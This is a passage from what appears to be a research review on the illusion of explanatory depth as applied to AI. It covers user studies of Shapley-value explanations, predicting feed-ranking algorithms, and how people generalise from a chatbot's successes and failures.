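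Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in three experiments that asking people to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining a zip cannot reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow, so the drop needs another explanation. The participants may have concluded that they probably overrate their understanding in general, which would be a sensible inference, or they may have become stricter about what each number on the scale means. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which happened.

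Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing what people know. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people had to add the pedals, chain and missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. Among 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% made at least one mistake that would have stopped the bicycle working properly, such as running the chain around both wheels. People did little better when choosing the correct picture from four, so poor drawing was not the main reason for the mistakes. Of 68 keen cyclists, only 9% made such a mistake in the drawing. The non-cyclists' average rating of their own knowledge, on a 7-point scale, barely changed, from 4.6 before the task to 4.5 after it, even though many of them had drawn an unworkable bicycle. Those who had rated themselves higher did tend to make fewer mistakes, so the ratings had some value.

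*Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, compared what people said they could explain with what they could recognise. More than 70% said they could explain climate change, but 41% could pick out the accepted scientific account from three options. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, where more than 70% also said they could explain it and at least 63% chose correctly. Recognising the right answer is easier than producing it, so these figures probably understate how many people would have struggled to explain the topics.

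### What other people know, and what they expect

People also judge their own understanding by what others seem to know. In work that Zemla and Corral review, people said they understood a phenomenon better when they had been told scientists understood it, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Shiffrin and colleagues describe a similar mistake, the illusion of explanatory completeness, in which people admit they don't fully understand something but assume that the best experts do. A chatbot user could easily make both mistakes by assuming that the company's engineers know exactly why the product behaves as it does.

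People may also overrate knowledge they feel they ought to have. In earlier studies, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overrated their understanding of historical topics more when they considered knowing about them socially desirable. In a 2024 experiment, they tested whether this happens automatically or through deliberate thought. They asked 255 Colombian university students to rate their understanding of events in national history and to explain those events. Some students made their first ratings under time pressure while holding patterns of dots and syllables in memory.

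Neither the desirability of the knowledge nor the extra mental load had a direct effect, so the experiment did not reproduce the earlier finding. In unplanned analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks overrated themselves more, and those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking overrated themselves less. A new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns. If social pressure does affect how people rate their understanding, it may do so for AI, since many workers now feel they ought to be able to explain it.

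### Search engines and chatbots as sources

People can mistake access to information for knowledge. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some people to search the internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, and told others not to. Everyone then rated how well they could explain topics from unrelated fields that nobody had looked up. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the comparison group had read the same information without searching for it.

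One objection is that the searchers took the question to include whatever they could find online. To check this, Fisher and colleagues showed people pictures of brains and asked them to choose the one that best matched how active their own brain would be while they answered. People who had searched chose pictures of more active brains, which suggests they were thinking of the knowledge in their own heads.

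Even information that teaches nothing can make people overrate their understanding. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. They became more confident that they could land one safely, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, tested whether a chatbot also inflates people's sense of understanding. The researchers divided 102 university students into three groups. One group asked a customised ChatGPT for explanations, which the researchers had controlled in advance. Another group received the same texts without the chatbot, and a control group received nothing. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations and then rated them. The chatbot group had the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating,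 and its explanations were less accurate than those of the group that read the same texts directly.

Because the texts were the same, the difference must come from how the students obtained them. They may have read a chatbot's reply less carefully, or the act of asking may have made the answer feel like their own. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, and with about 34 students per group, it gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The chatbot also explained other topics, so the experiment did not test whether students overrate their understanding of the chatbot itself. People who ask a chatbot how it works are both relying on its explanation and trying to understand the chatbot.

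### When an incomplete explanation is an illusion

Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists, too, usually believe they understand more than they do, and that having a model that predicts well makes this worse. Isaac Newton is one of their examples. In the 1690s he was asked which of three results was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly calculated that it was the first, but the explanation he gave would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem.

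An explanation can fit a result and still be wrong. With fair dice, the chance of at least one six in six throws is about 67%, and the chance of at least two sixes in twelve throws is about 62%. If the dice are loaded so that a six comes up a quarter of the time, the chances become about 82% and 84%, and the order reverses. An explanation of why the first chance is higher with fair dice must therefore be wrong if it would apply to any dice.

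Heck replied to Shiffrin and colleagues that if every explanation is incomplete, being incomplete isn't enough to make one an illusion. Otherwise all scientists would be under an illusion all the time, and the word would no longer distinguish good work from bad. Heck would reserve "illusion" for narrower cases, such as when scientists ignore evidence against an explanation or don't realise how limited its scope is. Scientists often disagree about which explanation is best, but can more easily agree that some are almost certainly wrong. Heck therefore recommends stating an explanation precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and recording its prediction before seeing the data so that nobody can quietly change it afterwards.

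This is a fairer standard for chatbot users too. The man with the walnut allergy is under an illusion if he assumes that his explanation will still hold after he deletes the March conversation, or if he dismisses a recipe with nuts in it as a fluke, but not merely because he knows nothing about tokens or weights. The 2002 procedure doesn't quite test for this. It shows that people overestimated how much detail they could produce, but they can do that and still know roughly where their explanation stops being reliable.

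### From zips to language models

These experiments give good reason to expect people to overrate their explanations of AI models. Three of the proposed causes apply to chatbots at least as strongly as to locks. Terms such as "training data" and "algorithm" are easy to repeat without knowing the mechanism, an explanation of a reply has no obvious place to stop, and few users ever have to give one. Chatbots are also easy to use, so people may mistake skill in using them for knowledge of how they work.

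Visibility could have the opposite effect, since a chatbot has no visible parts and people initially rated their understanding lower for devices with hidden parts. Users might therefore be more modest about how well they understand chatbots than bicycles. Studies of household objects cannot show which influence is stronger, and Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied the question directly with an AI model.

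The procedure is also harder to apply to language models. Participants can check their own explanation of a zip against a full account written by engineers. Engineers can also explain how a language model produces text token by token, but nobody can yet explain as fully why a large model gave one particular answer. A participant who reads the general explanation may become more confident, without good reason, that they understand why the model gave that answer.

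The ratings also don't measure how well people can predict what a system will do. A person who has used a chatbot every day for a year may know very well which requests it will get wrong and still rate their understanding of it 2 out of 7, while someone who rates theirs 6 may know the vocabulary but be surprised by half of the chatbot's replies.

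## User studies in which lay people learn about a model from explanations

Researchers have little evidence for checking a user's explanation of a large language model's answer. A small model that predicts loan defaults or apartment prices is much easier to work with. Researchers can let people study the model's predictions, with or without explanations, ask them how well they understand the model, and then test them on new cases. In many of these studies, the explanations are feature attributions.

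### Dividing the credit for one prediction

A widely used method of feature attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide fairly what several players earn by cooperating. AI researchers later applied it to models by treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as their earnings. The calculation starts from the average prediction for everyone, called the base value. It then adds a person's details one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. A detail's effect can depend on which others have already been added, so the calculation averages that effect over every possible order. These averages are the Shapley values, and adding them to the base value gives the model's prediction for that person.

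Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has both a job and a clean credit record, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Half the applicants have a job, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. A quarter of applicants therefore have both, so the base value is 0.25.

For an applicant with both a job and a clean record, revealing the job first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, because half of the people with jobs also have clean records. Revealing her record then raises it to 1. The job therefore contributes 0.25 and the record 0.5, and the opposite order swaps these amounts. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.375. These two values and the initial expected output of 0.25 add up to 1.

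These numbers are correct, but a reader could easily draw a false rule from them, such as "having a job adds 0.375 to anyone's score". The same calculation for the other kinds of applicant gives quite different numbers:

| Applicant | Output | Credit for job status | Credit for record | Effect of changing job status alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, clean record | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | Output falls to 0 |
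| Job, bad record | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | None |
| No job, clean record | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 | Output rises to 1 |
| No job, bad record | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | None |

An applicant with neither a job nor a clean record would see that being out of work had counted against him. He might spend months finding a job, reapply and be refused again, because having a job makes no difference to this model unless the record is clean.

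The shares also depend on who else applies. If nine in ten applicants had clean records, the woman with both would get a Shapley value of 0.475 for her job and only 0.075 for her record. She might conclude that her record hardly mattered, although the model would still refuse her without a clean one.

### A loan model and 147 participants

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people overrate what they learn about a model from Shapley values. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. A model that combined the votes of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, including credit history and number of dependents.

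Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers, nearly all graduates, took part online without one. The online group first spent five minutes studying 16 loans and the model's predictions, without explanations. Both groups then had up to ten minutes with a table that included the Shapley values. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also view other loans or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

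Participants then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions. Six questions asked which of five ranges a borrower's predicted risk fell into, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Finally, participants saw their results. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs and 7 meant they thought they also knew how the inputs combined.

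| Average rating after | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | Task not used | 4.33 |
| Predictions with Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after five minutes of seeing only the model's predictions, so they were not especially modest even when the mechanism was hidden. Seeing the Shapley values raised their ratings further. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 2.85 for the supervised group and 1.86 for guessing. Their wrong answers were often close. The average error was 1.07 ranges in the supervised group and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Both groups had learned something about the model,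 though less than many of them thought. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

Chromik and colleagues interpret this as an illusion of explanatory depth. The supervised group's results closely resemble those of the original experiments, because 48% lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation. Only 25% of the online group did, and the change in their average rating was not statistically significant. The large drop came when people saw their test results. It is sensible to lower a rating after a bad result, and people would do so even if writing an explanation had revealed no gaps in their knowledge. The online result therefore shows overconfidence but only partly matches the classic illusion.

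The researchers suspect that the online participants didn't think hard enough to notice the gaps. The online participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 6.7 minutes writing, while the supervised group spent 9.8 and 10.9 minutes. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the groups also differed in recruitment, education and whether a moderator was watching.

The study does not show whether Shapley values help people predict a model, because participants took the test only after seeing the values and no comparison group took it without seeing them. The lack of a comparison group also means that some of the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may have come from spending more time with the model.

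Six supervised participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments show how they drew general rules from single loans. One decided that credit history affected the prediction in the same way regardless of the other inputs, then found a loan that broke the rule. Some remembered that a combination, such as being self-employed in a rural area, meant high risk, but missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered. All six realised that the inputs interacted but often misjudged how much, which is the same difficulty as with the job and the credit record, but with seven inputs instead of two.

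### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. The researchers gave 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of disease. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate. For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two statements.

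One explanation was a bar chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall. It showed whether blood glucose was the most important, but not whether higher insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the bars did not indicate the direction of each measurement's effect. Another explanation was a map of how the prediction for one person changed with two measurements. It did not show whether those two mattered more than the other five.

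Participants correctly answered 85% of the questions about an explanation's actual content when it was the map, 68% when it was the bar chart, 53% when it was a sentence describing a change that would reverse the prediction, and 50% when it was the model's own formula or decision tree. Participants who saw the sentence were the most likely to recognise what they could not infer, but only 39% did so. Those who saw the map or the bar chart did significantly worse at this, although people found those explanations easier to understand.

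When the explanations answered a question, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. On the unanswerable questions about the bar chart and the model's formula or tree, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Participants had some sense of the problem, since their confidence averaged 67 out of 100 on the unanswerable questions and 72 on the others, but most still chose "true" or "false" when the question was unanswerable.

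### Data scientists and AI students

People with technical training also made these mistakes in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The researchers watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company use one of two explanation tools. One tool displayed the parts of a model that was designed to be readable, and the other calculated Shapley values for a more complex model. Both models predicted from American census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

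The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as can happen when software fills gaps in a dataset with the average. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

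Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% accurately explained what the scores on a chart for a single prediction meant, and another 16.4% were partly accurate. For charts of the whole model, 1.9% were accurate. Many still found reasons for what the charts showed. One decided that the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited assets. Inheritance might explain why the pattern exists in the population, but the participant used it as evidence that the model was sound.

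Some participants saw charts in which the researchers had switched the labels, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the content altogether. But their confidence in the explanations and their willingness to deploy the model were about the same as other participants'. About two-thirds of all those surveyed rated the model favourably for deployment.

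Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who were more confident in their understanding also tended to answer factual questions about the charts better (a correlation of 0.49), although very few could explain what the scores meant.

Training can also give people different reasons for the same mistake. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, showed people videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, but one gave reasons for them in everyday language, another only announced them, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of the future reward from each possible move. The numbers could show which move had the highest estimate, but not why.

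The participants were 96 students taking an AI course and 53 people who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The students ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, though they found the announcements easier to understand. Many assumed that the numbers indicated a sound method or would help them find faults later. A few worked out what the numbers were. The lay participants ranked the announcing robot higher on most measures, but not on intelligence. One said of the numbers, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

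The rankings recorded participants' impressions, so they do not show which group could have predicted the robots' moves better. The students and the lay participants, who came from a crowdsourcing website, may also have differed in ways other than AI training. Still, the written comments show that people in both groups treated the presence of numbers as evidence about how well the robot reasoned.

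### Explanations and hidden faults

Developers often hope that explanations will reveal when a model has gone wrong. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence* by giving AI systems a fault that should have been easy to find. The systems answered questions about pictures and explained each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, the researchers gave the system the picture without colour, but participants always saw it in full colour. The researchers chose questions that the system answered correctly with colour and incorrectly without it.

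Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Both groups rated the systems poorly when the colour was missing, since the answers were plainly wrong, but the explanations raised the ratings. Across the systems and sets of pictures, average ratings of overall competence were 1.60–1.91 out of 5 without explanations and 1.88–2.21 with them. Ratings of the ability to recognise colours also rose, from 1.69–1.84 to 1.93–2.36, although the systems had received no colour.

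For example, a system given a grey version of a summer scene answered that the season was autumn, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had apparently inferred the colour green from the trees. A participant looking at the colour picture would see green trees and could reasonably conclude that the system had detected their colour too.

The explanations did not hide the fault completely. People rated the model's colour recognition slightly lower than its recognition of shapes, materials or the general scene, whether or not they saw explanations. The explanations added little to what people could work out from the wrong answers alone.

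These sentences came from language models and may have had little to do with how the systems reached their answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by showing people the actual formula. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw how it calculated them. The simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount.

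People who saw this two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw a model with eight inputs and no formula, even though they said in the first experiment that they were slightly more confident in its predictions. Following the advice would usually have improved their estimates.

Seeing the formula became a disadvantage when the model made a large mistake. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, and the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who could not. The result was the same when the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the United States.

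People who couldn't see the formula expected the model to give this apartment a lower price than it did, apparently because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout. The researchers suspected that this false belief helped these people, because they wrote down a lower price before making their own estimate. The researchers also suspected that the figures in the formula distracted those who could see it from the number of bathrooms.

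The later experiments support the distraction explanation. In one, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Another left out the step in which people predicted the model's output, and the disadvantage returned. It largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People can therefore understand a model's calculation and still overlook what is unusual about a particular case, but a simple warning may prevent this.

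### Explanations and better decisions

The evidence on whether explanations improve decisions is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, including incorrect ones. It also cites a 2024 survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and the performance of people working with AI.

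The kind of explanation may account for some of the inconsistency. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to talk through their decisions about people's incomes and occupations. Feature attributions led them to accept more of the model's mistakes. They did better when they saw two similar cases, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer, and people and the model together then outperformed either alone. These examples, taken from the model's training data, can show a user that the model was wrong about a similar person, which feature attributions cannot do. But the sample was small, and an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues review found feature attributions more helpful than examples.

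In a more recent study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers showed 128 people charts of the kind that Kaur's data scientists had struggled with, both with and without an explanation written by a language model. People rated their own understanding and their trust in the system higher when they had the written explanation. Rated understanding rose about equally for people with and without a master's degree, and the results were similar among the 75 participants who had passed an attention check. These ratings do not measure how much people learned about the model, and the same is true of the ratings Chromik's participants gave after they first saw the Shapley values.

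Some users notice that an explanation leaves things out. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), another study with a loan task, found that users' understanding of an explanation depended on its type. One participant called an explanation very helpful but said it was hard to trust without knowing how the AI worked.

*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a way to test people's understanding without asking them to rate it. Participants see three image classifiers that make the same decisions on five pictures but explain them differently. They then choose the classifier they expect to be most accurate on new pictures. But the researchers selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers gave more reasonable explanations, so participants could succeed by choosing the classifier whose explanations looked most sensible. Outside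 the experiment, an inaccurate model might also give sensible-looking explanations.

### Small models and paid participants

Researchers could score participants' answers in these tests because the models were small. Chromik's model had seven inputs, and Xuan's were simple enough to print on a page. People who misunderstand models this small may well misinterpret an explanation that highlights a few words in a chatbot's prompt. But the comparison is uncertain, because chatbot users have a lifetime's experience of language and can guess many replies without an explanation, while few people have practised estimating a stranger's risk of default.

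Most participants also had little reason to study the models carefully. Chromik's online participants earned £3.75 for a session of about half an hour, and lost nothing if they misunderstood the model. A loan officer who was held responsible for bad loans might spend more than four minutes with the explanations, and would find out over several months which predictions had been wrong. Kaur's participants were professionals, but they were working on an unfamiliar dataset and did not have to rely on the model afterwards.

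Because the same people rated their understanding and took a test, these studies can show that people can feel informed about a model without being able to predict it. The size of this gap is harder to measure, because a rating of 4.6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular number of correct answers out of eight. A participant could know which inputs mattered most, as a rating of 4 implied, and still choose the wrong range for a borrower's risk. Experimenters can avoid this problem by scoring predictions directly if they want to know how well people can predict a system.

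## Experiments on whether people can predict what an algorithm will do

If a folk explanation only has to predict well, researchers can test it by giving people new cases and counting their correct predictions. Popowski and colleagues ran such a test with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms that rank posts in a social media feed. Their results are strong evidence that lay people can predict a complex algorithm without knowing how it works.

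Each participant worked with one algorithm without being told what it did. They began with a feed of 12 political posts from Twitter/X, six that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low. Each post showed its text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views, and participants could add more posts to the feed. In each of ten practice questions, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, then learned whether they were right. They then answered 30 test questions without feedback, earning ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15, the number expected from guessing. Finally, they described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

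### Three conditions for predicting an algorithm

Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions, however complicated it was inside:

- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. An algorithm that counted first-person pronouns failed this condition, because few people reading a political post notice how often it uses "I" or "we".
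- It is compact, meaning that people can think of it as one idea. One algorithm favoured good writing in some posts and bad writing in others, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median. Both features are familiar, but the combination isn't a single idea.
- It is aligned, meaning that it applies the idea as the person would. One algorithm was supposed to favour caring posts, but the model that judged how caring they were made too many mistakes on political posts.

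Ranking posts by severe toxicity met all three conditions. People notice abusive posts, think of abusiveness as one quality, and mostly agree with the software about extreme cases.

Participants predicted 85% of rankings correctly when their algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the least predictable algorithm that met the conditions was predicted more accurately (79.6%) than the most predictable one that didn't (61.6%).

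In the statistical analysis, none of the three conditions had a significant effect, alone or paired with another. Meeting all three multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 6.2, beyond anything the conditions contributed separately. Popowski and colleagues describe 6.2 as the ratio of the odds when all the conditions are met to the odds when none are, but the ratio calculated from their coefficients is about nine.

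The amount of computation behind a ranking had little effect on whether people could predict it. Two of the predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to score posts for writing quality or for how factual they sounded. People did little better than guessing when the algorithm used a much simpler calculation, the share of commas in a post's punctuation.

The two groups divided so cleanly partly because of the choice of algorithms. The researchers decided which ones met the conditions and looked for clear cases, some of them contrived, such as ranking by the proportion of odd digits in the engagement figures. In an earlier version of the study, people did significantly better than chance at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers found that participants could have succeeded by using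 other features that happened to correlate with the ratio, and later replaced this algorithm. The test was also fairly easy, because every question compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth.

### Right predictions from wrong accounts

Two of the researchers rated how closely each participant's account matched the real algorithm. People whose accounts matched completely predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, and those with a strong match predicted 90%. People whose accounts were completely wrong averaged 55%.

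However, only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave an account that strongly or completely matched their algorithm, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Popowski and colleagues report that these 125 made up 61% of the people who had those five algorithms. But each algorithm had about 50 participants, or about 250 across the five, so the share should be about 50%.

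The correction means that about half of the people with a predictable algorithm had not worked out what it did. The whole group still averaged 85%. If the half with matching accounts scored between 90% and 97.5%, the other half must have averaged roughly 73 to 80%, far better than guessing.

Across all 25 algorithms, 8% of participants, or about 100 people, scored at least 80% even though their explanation of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. One woman was right 87% of the time by putting the post with fewer words first, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got almost everything right by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old.

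These people succeeded because the features of posts are correlated. The clearest example is the algorithm that ranked posts by likes alone. On pairs like those in the test, ranking by replies, retweets or views would always have given the same order. A participant who believed that the algorithm counted replies could therefore have scored 30 out of 30 without any question revealing the mistake, like the broker whose rule fitted every loan decision he had seen.

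Her explanation would fail when the posts with the most replies were not the ones with the most likes. Suppose a senator's post gets 3,000 angry replies and 200 likes, while a post about a new library gets 100 replies and 2,000 likes. She would expect the senator's post to rank higher, but the algorithm would put the library post first. If she ran a campaign and asked her supporters to reply to its posts instead of liking them, the extra replies would not raise the posts' ranking.

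In a follow-up to their earlier study, Popowski and colleagues chose sets of posts without the correlations that participants had been relying on, and predictions were less accurate.

Participants also tended to think the algorithm used familiar features when it did not. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used likes, replies or similar figures. More than 50 people said they had added features to their first idea when practice questions contradicted it. One thought the ranking depended on the time of posting, got a few questions wrong, and decided that engagement mattered too. People who named several features rarely said how they combined. Such an account can explain almost any ranking afterwards, because at least one of the features will usually fit, but it gives no definite prediction beforehand.

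The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and each algorithm stayed the same throughout. Users of a real feed have months to notice patterns, but the platform can change the algorithm during that time and usually personalises what each user sees. The experiment did not test personalised feeds. Errors often matter most for chatbot users, and Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting an algorithm's errors is a different task from predicting its ordinary behaviour and may require more knowledge of how it works inside.

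### Generalising from one answer to another

Someone deciding whether to give a chatbot a task usually has to judge by how it did on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these judgements using questions from 79 tasks, from arithmetic to law. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

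For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, most people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT on the judgements collected so far and used it to choose pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. The final version of the BERT model estimated that people were more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than after seeing a right one (32%).

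This way of learning can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly conclude that the first can do only arithmetic, use it only for that, and get no wrong answers. The same user might see the second solve a hard calculus problem and trust it with all mathematics. If a third of the user's questions are then about single-variable calculus, a third of the model's answers will be wrong.

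The researchers then compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. For each question, *b* is the estimated belief that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

which the researchers averaged and rescaled so that the maximum was 1. A larger α gives more weight to the questions that the model got wrong. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and setting it to 99 represents one who wants to be at least 99% sure.

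With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. With α at 99, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can give people false confidence, and that this is most harmful when mistakes have serious consequences. Their explanation is plausible because people who see a model answer most questions correctly have many reasons to trust it on the rest.

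The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence about how people generalise. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. The difference of 0.013 means people's estimated confidence on those questions was only a percentage point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. GPT-4 also got fewer questions wrong. The beliefs in this comparison came from BERT's predictions, and the original participants did not know which model they were judging. People who know they are judging GPT-4 may start with quite different expectations.

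Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem, which made people more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. Llama-2 70B is now old, and a current model would probably get both questions right, but people would still have to guess where it makes mistakes.

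### Assuming that hard for people means hard for AI

A natural way for people to predict whether an algorithm will succeed at a task is to consider how hard they would find it themselves. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this approach with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard, so human difficulty barely helped predict its mistakes.

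Participants used a problem's difficulty for people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, participants forecasting ChatGPT's success lowered their estimates by about three points, while those forecasting another person's success lowered theirs by 6.5. People expected human difficulty to matter less for ChatGPT, but they still gave it far too much weight. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

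Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether experience would correct this belief. They had 117 people choose either a human or the AI to solve each of 60 problems, 30 labelled blue and 30 green, and showed them after each choice whether the chosen solver had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the problems of each colour, while humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for green problems.

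For some participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, as chatbots do. After all 60 problems, 34% of this group chose the AI for both colours, although this led to an average of 12 fewer correct answers per hundred blue problems. The other participants saw the same AI presented as a "black box" with no human traits, and only 15% of them made this mistake. In the first group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the second. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that presenting a chatbot like a person encourages people to apply a theory of ability that they learned from other people.

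Under this theory, ability is a single quantity, so anyone who can do hard mathematics can also do easy mathematics. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to odd mistakes outside the laboratory, using a chatbot that gives parents advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had answered the wrong question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to the subject than others. For a question about which car seat to buy, a closer answer might explain where to install one, while a stranger answer might recommend baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared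 with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. A person who recommended baby food when asked about car seats would seem very confused, but this chatbot gave useful answers most of the time.

A more recent experiment found less of this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

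People who had seen one, three and five failures bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell much less than the evidence warranted, though some participants may have disliked the risk or doubted their ability to write a good description.

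Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did lower people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them, so the two experiments don't flatly contradict each other. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an unfamiliar pattern of failures if they can see it clearly. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else, which its users easily remember. In the diagram experiment, all the failures were at one end of the difficulty scale, whereas ChatGPT's mathematical mistakes had no such pattern for users to learn.

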